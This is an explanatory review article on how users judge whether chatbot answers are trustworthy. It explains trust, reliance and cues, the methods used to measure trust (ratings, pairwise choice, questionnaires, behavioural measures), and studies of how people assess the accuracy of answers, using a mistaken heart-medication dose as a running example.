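# What makes a chatbot answer seem trustworthy: the qualities users judge, how their ratings relate, and whether they track reliability

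## Trust, trustworthiness and the cues that connect them

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which learn from huge collections of text to produce likely continuations of what a user types. People ask them about medicine, law and schoolwork and usually cannot check the answers, so they judge each answer by what they can see in it. Research on trust in chatbots examines how people make that judgement and how closely it matches the answer's actual quality.

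Suppose a man asks a chatbot how much of a heart medicine his mother can take now that her kidneys have weakened, and it recommends twice the safe dose. The answer still reads well, with a reason (weak kidneys clear the drug slowly, so it builds up), a named clinical guideline and closing advice to check with her doctor.

He can see the wording, the reason, the name of the guideline and the warning, but all of these could look the same if the dose were right, so he can't tell from them that the number is wrong. He also can't see how often this chatbot gets doses wrong, and he would have to open the guideline to find out whether the number is in it.

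Errors like this one do occur. *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (UW–Madison School of Pharmacy, 2026) reports that Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues found mistakes in heart-medication dosing, including a dangerously high dose, in OpenEvidence, an AI search tool for clinicians. According to *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026), Doximity reported in October 2026 that general-purpose models still get doses wrong. Doximity is not a neutral source, because it sells a competing dose-checking tool.

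Readers need information from outside the answer to spot a wrong dose. For *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche (2026) gave four chatbots the medication lists of 100 elderly hospital patients in October 2024 and collected 1,600 answers. A pharmacist scored the answers out of 21 points against a German dosing database and the drugs' official product information. Only 8 points were for the dose, and the rest were for completeness, references and reminders to involve professionals, so an answer could in principle score 62% without earning any points for its dose.

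### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust* is a user's willingness to depend on an answer or a chatbot when it could be wrong. This definition is adapted from research on organisations. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, expecting that party to do something that matters, whether or not one can monitor or control them. Trust in this sense is an attitude, so the son trusts the answer if he is prepared to give the dose.

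*Reliance* is acting on an answer, as the son would by giving the dose. People can rely on an answer without much trust in it. A nurse on a night shift with no pharmacist to call may use a figure she doubts. The son may also be ready to depend on the answer but never do so because the doctor phones first. *Why we believe chatbots* (Jaidka and Cai, 2026) cites a survey of over 48,000 people in 47 countries in which two thirds used AI regularly but less than half were willing to trust it. Heavy use is therefore poor evidence of trust. The harm, though, comes from acting on an answer. The paper also cites a patient who spent weeks in hospital with bromide poisoning after following a chatbot's dietary suggestion.

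*Trustworthiness* means the properties that make an answer or a chatbot worth depending on, whatever anyone believes about it. *Perceived trustworthiness* is a user's judgement of those properties. The son's answer seems trustworthy but isn't. A trustworthy answer may also fail to seem so, for example if it gives the correct dose in clumsy English and cites no source.

A person can judge an answer favourably without trusting it. The son might think the answer is probably right but refuse to act on it, because an overdose could kill his mother. People also sometimes trust on almost no judgement. Mayer and colleagues call a person's general readiness to trust others their *propensity to trust*, and argue that it shapes trust before the person knows anything about the other party.

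Gulati and Oliver (2026) argue in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* that policy documents tend to conflate trust with trustworthiness. The European Commission's seven requirements for "trustworthy AI", which include transparency, accountability and technical robustness, concern how developers should build systems. Gulati and Oliver argue that users respond to other things, such as fluent language, a human-like manner and ease of use. They also predict that meeting the requirements could lower trust, since a chatbot that discloses its error rate looks less competent, but they ran no experiment to test this.

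### Cues

A *cue* is a visible feature of an answer from which a user infers a quality they can't see directly. The idea comes from a model by Schlicker and Langer, summarised in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), in which users look for cues to a system's actual trustworthiness and base their perception of it on them. According to *Trust in AI* (2024), for that perception to be accurate, a cue must be relevant to the system's real performance and available to the user, who must detect it and interpret it correctly.

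In the son's case, the process can fail at any of these points. The chatbot's error rate on heart medicines would be highly relevant, but the answer does not show it. The answer does name the guideline, but he may skim past it. Or he may notice the name and take the mere presence of a reference as proof, in which case he has detected the cue but misread it.

Some cues sway users' trust even though they are irrelevant to whether a system is trustworthy. Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, call these "prominent irrelevant trustworthiness cues" and urge developers to watch for them. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) gives the example of interface design, which can make a system seem more reliable than it is if the page is polished, or less reliable if it is ugly.

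Fluent, expert-sounding prose is a harder case, because among people it is a reasonable cue to knowledge. The philosopher P. D. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots* (2025), points out that someone who learns to write like a physicist usually picks up some physics on the way. A language model learns the style directly from text, so the style is no longer a sign of knowledge. Jaidka and Cai go further, arguing that the cues users rely on carry no independent information about accuracy, since the same system produces both the cues and the content. That seems too strong as a general rule. A citation can take the user to a source outside the system, and researchers have to measure whether wording or detail correlates with correctness.

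Trust can also match a system's trustworthiness by luck. If the dose had been right, the son would have been correct to trust the answer, even though he trusted it because of its tidy sentences. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) counts trust as *warranted* when its level matches the system's trustworthiness. Jaidka and Cai use a stricter test, which also requires the trustworthiness to cause the trust. The son's trust would pass the first test but fail the second, because it came from the tidy sentences, which could also lead him to trust a wrong answer next time.

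### Ability, benevolence and integrity

According to Mayer and colleagues, people judge someone's trustworthiness by three characteristics, which they condensed from earlier lists, one of which had ten entries. *Ability* is skill within a particular domain, so a firm may trust a technician with an analysis but not with an important customer. *Benevolence* is the extent to which the truster believes the other person wants to do them good, apart from any profit in it. *Integrity* is the extent to which the truster believes the other person keeps to principles the truster finds acceptable. Mayer and colleagues note that Aristotle similarly based a speaker's credibility on the audience's view of the speaker's intelligence, character and goodwill.

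Mayer and colleagues use the example of a mentor at work. A kind mentor who doesn't know how the company runs can wreck a junior colleague's career. If the junior colleague confides a mistake, a capable and principled mentor who feels no attachment to them may use that information to benefit the company. Mayer and colleagues conclude that the three characteristics can vary independently and that a perceived lack of any one can undermine trust.

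Accuracy fits this scheme best, under ability, but it fits only loosely. Ability describes how a source performs over many occasions, while accuracy describes a single answer, so a source's ability doesn't determine whether any one answer is accurate.

*Harmlessness*, the avoidance of dangerous, abusive or otherwise damaging content, describes what is in an answer and doesn't require benevolence, though the two can look alike. It also relates to more than one category in the scheme. The double dose is harmful because of a lack of ability, but accurate instructions for poisoning someone are harmful too. A chatbot that declines every question about doses produces harmless text, and a user may see integrity in its consistent refusals, but it helps the son less than a friend who wished him well would.

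*Explanation quality*, meaning how clearly and fully an answer seems to give reasons, is a cue rather than one of the three qualities. Users infer from good reasons that the source knows the subject (ability) and is open about its grounds (integrity). This inference can be wrong even when the source is usually accurate. *Performance of DeepSeek-R1, ChatGPT (GPT-o3-mini), and Gemini 2.0 Flash* compared the three chatbots on German medical exam questions and found that each was highly accurate but occasionally gave highly plausible explanations that were wrong.

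A more basic problem with applying Mayer and colleagues' definition to chatbots is that it covers only a party whom the trusting person perceives "to act and react with volition". Because this depends on perception, a user who feels that a chatbot cares about her can judge its benevolence whether or not it has any. Liao and Sundar adapt the scheme to AI by speaking of ability, "intention benevolence" and "process integrity", which lets designers describe what the system is for and how it works instead of its character. Gulati and Oliver suggest that users think of a chatbot as a highly skilled salesperson whose objectives are set by the organisation deploying it, in which case a question about the chatbot's benevolence is a question about that organisation.

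Predictability is no substitute for ability, benevolence or integrity. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always "shoots the messenger", who is perfectly predictable but whom nobody brings bad news. Barbonus and colleagues repeated their questions eight days later and found no significant difference in overall scores. Gemini's median score in German stayed at about 43%.

### One answer, one chatbot, chatbots in general

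A user can judge a single answer, a particular chatbot, or chatbots in general. Mayer and colleagues warned that researchers who do not specify who trusts whom tend to switch from one party to another, or from individuals to groups, without noticing. Readers of chatbot research can easily confuse answers, particular chatbots, and chatbots in general in the same way.

One good answer from a chatbot is weak evidence that the next will be good. In 2023, Magnus asked ChatGPT about the argument from inductive risk, a much-discussed topic in the philosophy of science, and got a pretty good account. He then asked about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a related idea whose name appears in only a handful of papers, and the answers were often terrible. People can reasonably test a human expert on a topic they already know, because the expert's knowledge is unlikely to end exactly where theirs does.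 But a user who tested ChatGPT this way on the first topic would have been wrong to trust its answers on the second. Newer models may well handle that example, but their ability is still domain-specific.

Evidence about one chatbot does not carry over to another either. In the dosing study, median scores ranged from 42.9% for Gemini asked in German to 76.2% for ChatGPT asked in English, and the choice of language shifted scores by at most 4.8%. Companies also update their chatbots without renaming them, so these figures describe the models of October 2024, not the current versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. Even a good average score would not settle the son's question, particularly since ChatGPT's scores fell as patients' kidney function got worse.

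The 47-country survey was about AI in general, and people's stated trust in AI may not match whether they believe a particular answer. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* is narrower, comparing how students and employees saw their own university's chatbot with how they saw ChatGPT. But their opinions of the two products still don't show how a user would treat a given answer.

### Can a chatbot be a witness?

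Some philosophers doubt that "trust" is the right word to use about chatbots. Accepting someone's word, which philosophers call accepting *testimony*, depends on both competence and sincerity. When a student mentions that she is from Vermont, for example, Magnus believes her because he assumes she knows where she is from and is being sincere. Magnus argues that chatbots have no beliefs in the usual sense. Knowledge, on most accounts, requires belief, and sincerity requires that what a speaker says could differ from what the speaker believes. He concludes that chatbots can neither know things nor be sincere, so it makes no sense to trust them as one trusts a witness.

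The best reply is that all this is true but doesn't matter, because people depend on things that have no beliefs. Magnus himself accepts an online shop's notice that a product is out of stock, and he discusses several philosophers whose views allow for such cases. C. T. Nguyen describes trust in objects as an unquestioning attitude towards them. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller call the output of AI "quasi-testimony". On this view, a chatbot is like a thermometer, and a user needs only good reason to think it reliable.

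Magnus answers that users lack such a reason. A chatbot's reliability shifts with the version, the topic and the phrasing of the question, so no single figure describes it. That is true of chatbots overall, but narrower figures are possible. Barbonus and colleagues produced some for four named products, using one kind of question in one fixed wording. A user whose question falls within a tested range has some evidence of how reliable the answer is. The son's question, typed in his own words, probably falls outside it. Magnus also cites a lawyer whom ChatGPT assured in 2023 that some invented court cases were real, when it had no access to the legal databases. That example is dated, since mainstream chatbots now increasingly search for sources and display them, as Jaidka and Cai note, but the change does not affect Magnus's argument about sincerity.

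Willingness to depend on an answer is compatible with either view, since people can depend on a witness or on a thermometer. The dispute matters more for interpreting ratings of benevolence and integrity. If Magnus is right, a chatbot cannot be honest, and a user who rates it "honest" may be expressing her opinion of the company or simply reporting that earlier answers turned out to be correct.

### Reading a correlation and a Cohen's d

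Research on these judgements often reports a *correlation coefficient*, usually written *r*, which measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. It runs from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no consistent pattern) to +1 (they rise in step). Barbonus and colleagues found a correlation of −0.215 between ChatGPT's scores and the severity of kidney impairment, a weak tendency towards worse answers for sicker patients. Squaring the coefficient gives roughly the share of variation that the two measures have in common, here about 5%. Their scoring system had a fairly strong correlation of 0.650 with the verdicts of an expert panel, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.012 to 0.912, so the estimate is very imprecise.

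A correlation does not show that one thing causes the other or that the two agree. If a user rates every answer exactly two points higher than an expert does, their ratings have a correlation of 1, even though the user is too generous every time. Calibration (whether the level of trust matches how often answers are right) therefore needs a separate measure from discrimination (whether correct answers get higher ratings than wrong ones).

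*Cohen's d* expresses the difference between two averages in units of the ordinary spread of the scores:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

If users rated answers with sources at 5.0 on average on a seven-point scale and answers without sources at 4.5, and ratings in each group typically differed from the group's average by about one point, *d* would be 0.5. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the ratings followed a bell curve, about 69% of those for answers with sources would be above the average for answers without them, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

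## How trust in chatbot answers is measured

To find out whether the son trusts the chatbot's dose, a researcher could ask him to rate the answer, show him a second answer and see which he prefers, give him a questionnaire about chatbots, or watch what he does with the medicine. These methods can give different results, since he might rate the answer six out of seven and still phone the doctor. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) cites a review by Kohn and colleagues that found more than 30 measures of trust in automation, including physiological ones.

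### Rating one answer

The quickest method is to show people an answer and ask how much they trust it, usually on a scale of 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* gave clinicians AI recommendations for a series of written patient cases. The clinicians rated how much they trusted each recommendation, how transparent it seemed and how likely they were to act on it. The researchers averaged the three ratings into a trust score and separately recorded whether the clinician accepted the recommendation.

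Ratings of individual answers let researchers follow trust as it rises and falls. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) collects a trust rating after every decision to test whether the rating predicts what people do the next time the AI disagrees with them.

Participants have to decide for themselves what "trust" means. If the son gives the answer 5 out of 7, he may mean that the dose is probably right, that he would give it, or that he has found this chatbot useful before. Averaging several ratings doesn't help if they concern different things. A clinician who gives a recommendation 7 for transparency, 4 for trust and 1 for likelihood of acting gets the same score as a colleague who answers 4 each time, though she is much less likely to follow it. Researchers also use different labels for the same results. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports correlations from a fact-checking experiment under "subjective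 trust", and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the same correlations under "subjective reliance".

### Choosing between two answers

One way to measure trust is to show people two answers side by side and ask which they trust more. The son, for example, might choose between an answer that recommends 8 mg and names a guideline and one that recommends 4 mg in a single blunt sentence. Choosing is easier than scoring, and it avoids the problem that some people give high marks to everything.

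Researchers often convert many such choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which *a* and *b* are the scores of answers A and B:

P(A chosen over B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, people should choose A about 73% of the time. The same is true if A scores −4 and B scores −5, because only the difference between the scores matters. We therefore can't tell from the choices whether people trust either answer. The son may prefer the 8 mg answer but still be unwilling to act on it.

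Subtracting one rating from another has the same weakness, but researchers can go back to the original ratings. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of health questions, subtracted each participant's trust rating for web search from their rating for the AI. A difference of +1 could mean 5 for the AI and 4 for web search, or 2 and 1.

People also prefer answers for reasons other than trust. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) examines how people choose among AI advisors that match their own decisions and values to different degrees. On a moral question with no agreed answer, someone may pick the advisor that agrees with them. People may also not act on the advice they prefer. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that neither AI nor human advice changed what people did in a task with incentives.

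### How researchers build a questionnaire

People can interpret a single question about trust in different ways, so researchers often ask a dozen and combine the answers. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), people planned a trip, solved a quiz and summarised an article with a chatbot's help. After each task they rated twelve statements from 1 to 7, such as "The system is deceptive", "I am wary of the system" and "The system is dependable". Agreeing with a negative statement indicates less trust, so researchers normally reverse those ratings (a 7 becomes a 1) before adding up the scores. The statements come from a scale that Jian and colleagues published in 2000, which Patton describes as the most cited measure of trust in automation. One of them, "I am familiar with the system", is a poor measure of trust because a person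 can be very familiar with a chatbot that is often wrong.

*Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) used 14 questionnaire statements, or *items*, drawn from earlier theory and questionnaires. They covered competence, benevolence, integrity, emotional responsiveness and transparency. In March 2025, the researchers tested the items on 200 people and kept the 127 responses that passed attention checks. The ratings fell into three groups rather than one for each of the five qualities.

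Researchers use *factor analysis* to find groups of ratings that move together. For example, people who call a chatbot reliable usually call it dependable too, and factor analysis models both ratings as reflecting one unobserved variable, called a *factor*. An item's *loading* measures how closely it follows a factor. Researchers use *exploratory* factor analysis to find how many factors suit the data, and *confirmatory* factor analysis to test a structure they have already chosen, preferably on different people. They name the factors themselves, since the analysis shows only which ratings move together.

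They then check *internal consistency*, the extent to which items meant to measure the same thing produce similar ratings. The usual statistic is *Cronbach's alpha*:

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the items' variances / variance of the total score)

Here *k* is the number of items, and variance is the square of the standard deviation. For example, if three items each have a variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the items' variances add up to 3, but the total score has a variance of 6. The total varies more because people who rate one item high tend to rate the others high too. Alpha is then 3/2 × (1 − 3/6) = 0.75. If the items were uncorrelated, the total would have a variance of 3 and alpha would be 0. If each person gave all three items the same rating, the total would have a variance of 9 and alpha would be 1.

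Researchers commonly treat an alpha of 0.7 as acceptable, but a long questionnaire reaches that easily. Twelve items that all correlate with one another at 0.5 have an alpha of 0.92. Asking about near-synonyms also raises alpha. Three questions about a chatbot's friendliness could have an excellent alpha without measuring trust.

Researchers also test whether scores on trust scales change as trust should. McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, compared people's scores on the Jian scale for AI systems that performed well or badly. Scores were much higher for the good performers, with a Cohen's *d* of 1.6 for a self-driving car and 1.9 for both a virtual assistant and a medical diagnosis app. The scale therefore detects differences in performance that people can perceive. Users who can't perceive a chatbot's error rate could give a bad chatbot the same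 high score as a good one.

### The Trust-In-LLMs Index

De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Identifying Factors of Individuals' Trust in Large Language Models*, developed a questionnaire for large language models (LLMs). They based it on the management researcher Daniel McAllister's distinction between two kinds of trust in colleagues: *affective* trust, which is based on an emotional bond, and *cognitive* trust, which is based on a judgement of competence and reliability. They wrote four items for each kind and first had GPT-4 fill in the questionnaire 800 times while posing as Americans of different ages, incomes and education. Between May and August 2024 they gave it to 1,000 people in the United States. The factor analyses included only the 521 who had used an LLM, with 260 in the exploratory analysis and 261 in the confirmatory one.

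| What the item describes | Result |
|---|---|
| Feeling at ease sharing ideas with LLMs | Dropped |
| Dismay if access suddenly stopped | Closeness |
| Expecting a caring response to worries about wellbeing | Closeness |
| Spending a lot of time improving prompts | Closeness |
| Finding LLMs competent and precise, without hallucinations (confident falsehoods) | Dropped |
| Relying on LLMs not to make work harder through carelessness | Reliance |
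| Trusting results overall but keeping the last word | Reliance |
| Trusting LLMs more than other people | Reliance |

De Duro and colleagues named the two dimensions "closeness with LLMs" and "reliance on LLMs". The second name is confusing because the items measure an attitude, and nobody in the study acted on an answer. Having the final say is an odd sign of trust, and De Duro and colleagues suspect that people responded mainly to the opening words about trusting the results.

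De Duro and colleagues dropped two items because each loaded on both factors. One of them, about competence and hallucinations, had loadings of 0.40 and 0.43. They call it redundant, saying the other reliance items already carry the same information. But their own check for redundant items had found none, and an item that loads about equally on two factors doesn't necessarily duplicate another item. None of the six remaining items covers whether LLMs' answers are correct, so a user who finds ChatGPT caring and useful but often wrong could score high.

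The evidence that closeness and reliance are separate dimensions is weak. In the exploratory analysis, two of the four statistical criteria supported one factor and two supported two factors. De Duro and colleagues chose two, partly because theory predicted it. The two-factor model fitted the confirmatory sample well, but the factors had a correlation of 0.94, above the limit of 0.85 that the researchers had earlier used for treating factors as separate. The items within each dimension are consistent with one another, with an alpha of 0.893 for closeness and 0.781 for reliance.

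De Duro and colleagues defend the distinction between closeness and reliance by pointing to other traits. Cognitive flexibility, the ability to adapt one's thinking to new circumstances, correlated with reliance but not with closeness, though the correlation was only 0.07. The study used Kendall's tau, which compares rankings and usually gives smaller values than *r*. Both dimensions rose slightly with extraversion (0.16 for each) and openness to experience (0.10 for closeness and 0.14 for reliance). Both fell slightly with neuroticism and with levels of depression and stress that software estimated from emotion words the participants listed (−0.12 to −0.15). Men and younger people scored higher on both.

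A much larger difference separated people who had used LLMs from those who hadn't. On a scale from 6 to 30, users averaged 14.55 and non-users 7.42 (Cohen's *d* of about 1.5). Some of this difference comes from the questions themselves, since someone who has never used an LLM can't spend much time improving prompts. The users' average is below the middle of the scale, so even they mostly disagreed with the statements.

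Like most trust questionnaires, the index measures a general attitude. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* also includes 11 general items about "AI assistants like ChatGPT or similar tools", which mix beliefs about AI with willingness to follow its advice. Reading the wrong dose would change the son's score on either measure only if the answer changed his opinion of chatbots as a whole.

### Performance trust and moral trust

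Some questionnaires separate trust in a chatbot's competence and reliability (*performance trust*) from trust in its benevolence, openness and ethics (*moral trust*). Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025), in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, measured both in 25 people (nine non-binary or transgender people, eight women and eight men). Participants spent about an hour discussing ChatGPT and reading stories it had written about men, women and non-binary people, and filled in the questionnaire before and after.

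Participants rated ChatGPT higher on performance than on morality, and men gave the highest ratings on both. Non-binary participants trusted its performance more than women did, but their moral trust was about as low as the women's. A single score combining both kinds of trust would have hidden this difference. Many non-binary participants found ChatGPT's stories about non-binary people condescending, but they could still consider it competent at other things.

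Both kinds of trust were lower after the interview. Gaba and colleagues can't say whether the discussion changed participants' minds or participants gave the ratings they thought the interviewer wanted. With eight or nine people per group, the gender differences may not hold for users in general.

Larger questionnaires support a similar division. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) uses an 11-item scale based on Mayer and colleagues' ability, benevolence and integrity. Ratings of benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.966, so the researchers merged them into "human-like trust" and kept ability separate as "functionality trust". Participants hardly distinguished benevolence from integrity when judging an AI, although Mayer and colleagues argued that the two can vary independently.

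Performance trust may also be the better predictor of behaviour. In the experiment in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people approved or rejected experts' advice, talked to an AI and then decided again. Depending on the condition, 38% to 44% switched from approval to rejection. When the researchers controlled for people's initial positions, trust in the AI's competence was the only dimension of trust that predicted siding with it. The effect was small and only just statistically significant (β = 0.209, p = 0.040).

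### Watching what people do

People are not always good judges of themselves. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) pooled three studies that compared people's ratings of their own knowledge of AI with their test results, and found almost no correlation (0.055). All three studies came from one research programme, but the result is a reason to observe people's behaviour as well as ask them about it.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. In 20 of them, participants made a first decision, saw the AI's advice and could then change their decision. This design allows two common measures. The *agreement rate* is the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice, and the *switch rate* is the share of decisions that people change after seeing it. Some researchers count only cases where the AI disagreed with the person's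 first decision.

For numerical answers, researchers can also calculate the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If the son first thinks of 4 mg, the chatbot recommends 8 mg, and he settles on 5 mg, the weight is (5 − 4) / (8 − 4) = 0.25. A weight of 0 means he ignored the chatbot, and 1 means he adopted its answer.

The agreement rate, the share of a person's final answers that match the AI's, can be high without any trust. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked 298 people to predict whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out, with help from a simulated AI that was right 11 times. A participant whose first choice matched the AI's prediction in 12 cases and who never changed her mind would have an agreement rate of 80%. So would a participant who matched it in six cases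 and then switched to its prediction in six of the other nine, but only he would have given up his own opinion for the AI's.

To measure switches, researchers must ask participants to make a choice before they see the advice, and this can alter what they do next. In a study by Spillner and colleagues, half the participants chose first and half saw the prediction straight away. Those who chose first accepted wrong predictions more often, although earlier research had suggested that choosing first would make people more careful.

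Outside the laboratory, researchers have to infer trust from what users do, such as copying text or asking follow-up questions. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) examines real conversations with chatbots and notes that the logs show what users say next but mostly don't record what they believe or later decide. For example, a user could thank the chatbot and then phone a doctor, and the log would show only the thanks.

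Checking an answer, for example by opening its citations, often signals distrust. A participant in *Show me the evidence* said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". In two small studies of automation that Patton reviewed, people who trusted a system more monitored it less (average *r* = −0.31). But in another study, where people had to click to see more information, those who trusted the system more looked more often (*r* = 0.35). People also check answers they believe if a mistake would be serious enough.

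### How well stated trust predicts reliance

People with high trust scores follow advice only modestly more often than people with low ones, which suggests that questionnaires and behaviour don't measure the same thing. Patton averaged correlations between self-reported trust and actual dependence on automation, such as alarms and decision aids, and found a weighted mean of 0.15. Trust scores therefore accounted for about 2% of the variation in behaviour. Individual results ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and some came from experiments with only six people. Patton and Wickens (2024) also describe the average correlation as "quite low" in the published review, *The relationship of trust and dependence*.

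Newer experiments with AI advice find a somewhat stronger link. Spillner and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.25 between trust scores and agreement rate (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.35), and the same correlation between trust scores and switch rate. Agreement rate and switch rate had a correlation of 0.70. Among the dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, trust explained 5.8% of the variation in weight of advice, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24.

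*Show me the evidence* reports a higher correlation, 0.425, between trust in an AI fact-checker and agreement with it. This figure calls for caution because the paper also reports negative correlations within the groups that saw different explanations. Negative correlations within groups can produce a positive one overall, but only if the groups differ sharply in both average trust and average agreement.

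If measures of trust and reliance both followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.15 would mean that about 55% of the more trusting half of users were also in the more reliant half, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The share would be 58% at a correlation of 0.25 and 64% at 0.425. None of these figures comes from a meta-analysis of chatbots. The nearest evidence is an experiment by Schmitt and colleagues, cited in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*. People answered comprehension questions with help from a conversational bot, and their stated trust differed so much from their behaviour that Schmitt and colleagues called it a "trust reliance paradox". Spillner and colleagues think "paradox" is too strong for their own data, in which trust and reliance rise together slightly.

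The weakness is partly due to measurement error, since a few decisions give only a rough estimate of how readily a person follows advice. If a trust questionnaire had a reliability of 0.8 and a behavioural measure had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.40 would be measured as about 0.25. But error probably isn't the whole explanation. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, people who knew little about universities reported less trust in the AI but relied on it as much as the others.

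Trust also depends on the stakes. Gaba and colleagues asked 25 participants whether they would recommend ChatGPT to a doctor who was unsure of a diagnosis, and 17 were reluctant, although all of them used it at least weekly. Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people are less likely to follow AI advice blindly when a right answer is worth the effort, as with an email to their boss, than when they are classifying the mood of a tweet.

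Whether people use a chatbot also depends on the alternatives. For a game show with money at stake, 13 of Gaba and colleagues' participants would have consulted a search engine, books or an online community. Six would have used ChatGPT, one of them if there were only 10 or 20 seconds to answer. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but turned to AI more, because they found it easier to approach socially.

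Users can also rely on themselves instead of a chatbot. In Patton's warehouse-management experiment, people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in themselves. A user with little trust in a chatbot may still accept its answer if he has even less confidence in his own.

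## Perceived accuracy: how users decide that an answer is correct

*Perceived accuracy* is how correct a user thinks an answer is. Researchers usually measure it by asking users directly. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), Do, Dugan and colleagues asked 104 employees of a technology company, "How accurate do you think this AI-generated response is?" They asked separately how much the employees trusted the system that wrote it.

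*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American users and found that their most common reason for double-checking AI answers was to make sure the information was accurate (58.5%). But people often ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer, which makes them poor judges of its accuracy. A pharmacist, for example, could spot the mistake in the son's answer immediately but would have had little reason to ask the question.

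Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work* describes interviews with 129 people, mostly experienced users, who had signed up for the company's courses on AI. Sixty-two of them named something that made checking difficult, most often a lack of expertise in the subject. The researchers had expected lack of time to be the most common problem. One participant watched gardening videos to learn enough to evaluate the chatbot's advice.

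### What users go by

People who know something about a subject can compare the answer with what they know, but a little knowledge can mislead them. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong. Participants could look things up anywhere, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Those who felt more familiar with a topic agreed with the chatbot more often, whether it was right or wrong. A rise of one standard deviation in familiarity raised the odds of accepting a wrong answer by about half.

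One question asked which single man-eating animal had caused the most deaths, and the chatbot wrongly answered the *Anopheles* mosquito. Many people know that mosquitoes kill more humans than any other animal, so the answer feels right, but mosquitoes spread disease and don't eat people. The correct answer was the Champawat tigress, which lived in Nepal and northern India in the late 19th century. Some of the familiarity ratings may be inflated, because participants gave them after answering and may have felt familiar with a topic because they had just read about it.

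Users who can't check an answer against their own knowledge often judge it by whether it sounds right. A participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) explained, "If the answers seem strange to me, I follow my gut instinct." Most participants in Yazan and colleagues' study also mentioned intuition as a reason to look further. Intuition can catch an absurd answer, such as a dose of half a kilogram, but not a plausible wrong one like the son's.

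Users also look for agreement between sources, which was the most common theme when Yazan and colleagues asked how people had decided whether to believe the chatbot. This is a sensible test if the sources are independent, but they may all repeat the same mistake. For example, one question was which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The chatbot wrongly answered elephants. Bottlenose dolphins did so in a 2001 study and Asian elephants in a 2006 one, but the elephant study became better known, and several websites list elephants as the first. A participant who checked the answer on one of those websites would have found it confirmed.

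Visiting more ordinary websites did not predict better answers in this experiment. People who consulted more AI tools chose the right answer more often overall, but they did no better on the questions where they used more AI tools than usual. The advantage may therefore come from the kind of person who consults several tools.

Past experience with chatbots also matters. One participant used ChatGPT throughout the day and said they trusted it "kind of blindly". In their written explanations, 19 participants said they trusted chatbots by default and 31 said they distrusted them. People also guess which questions will be hard for a chatbot. The harder participants thought a question was for the chatbot, the less they agreed with its answer, and this perceived difficulty predicted agreement more strongly than whether the answer was right. But participants rated difficulty after answering, so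 some may have called a question hard because they had already noticed a mistake in the chatbot's answer.

Experience is a good guide only if users notice the mistakes. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 81% said they had received an inaccurate answer in the previous 30 days, including 27% who said this happened rarely. The other 19% said it never had, but they could only report errors they had noticed. Some errors are easy to see, such as the links that took one of Warren and colleagues' interviewees to websites that didn't exist. Users discover others only later. Anthropic's interviewers collected 18 accounts of missed errors, and half of the people who gave them had since changed how they worked, for example by making Claude quote its source before recommending anything.

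### Accurate, believable and trustworthy

Warren and colleagues carried out their survey in May 2025 through the polling company YouGov, with adults who used an AI chatbot at least once a month. Respondents rated the AI answers they had received from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very"):

| Quality | Average rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Believable | 3.41 | 1.07 |
| Accurate | 3.39 | 1.02 |
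| Trustworthy | 3.14 | 1.08 |
| Biased | 2.30 | 1.21 |

The average ratings for "believable" and "accurate" are almost identical, as one would expect if people judge accuracy largely by plausibility. The similarity doesn't prove that they do, because two ratings can have the same average even if different people gave the high scores.

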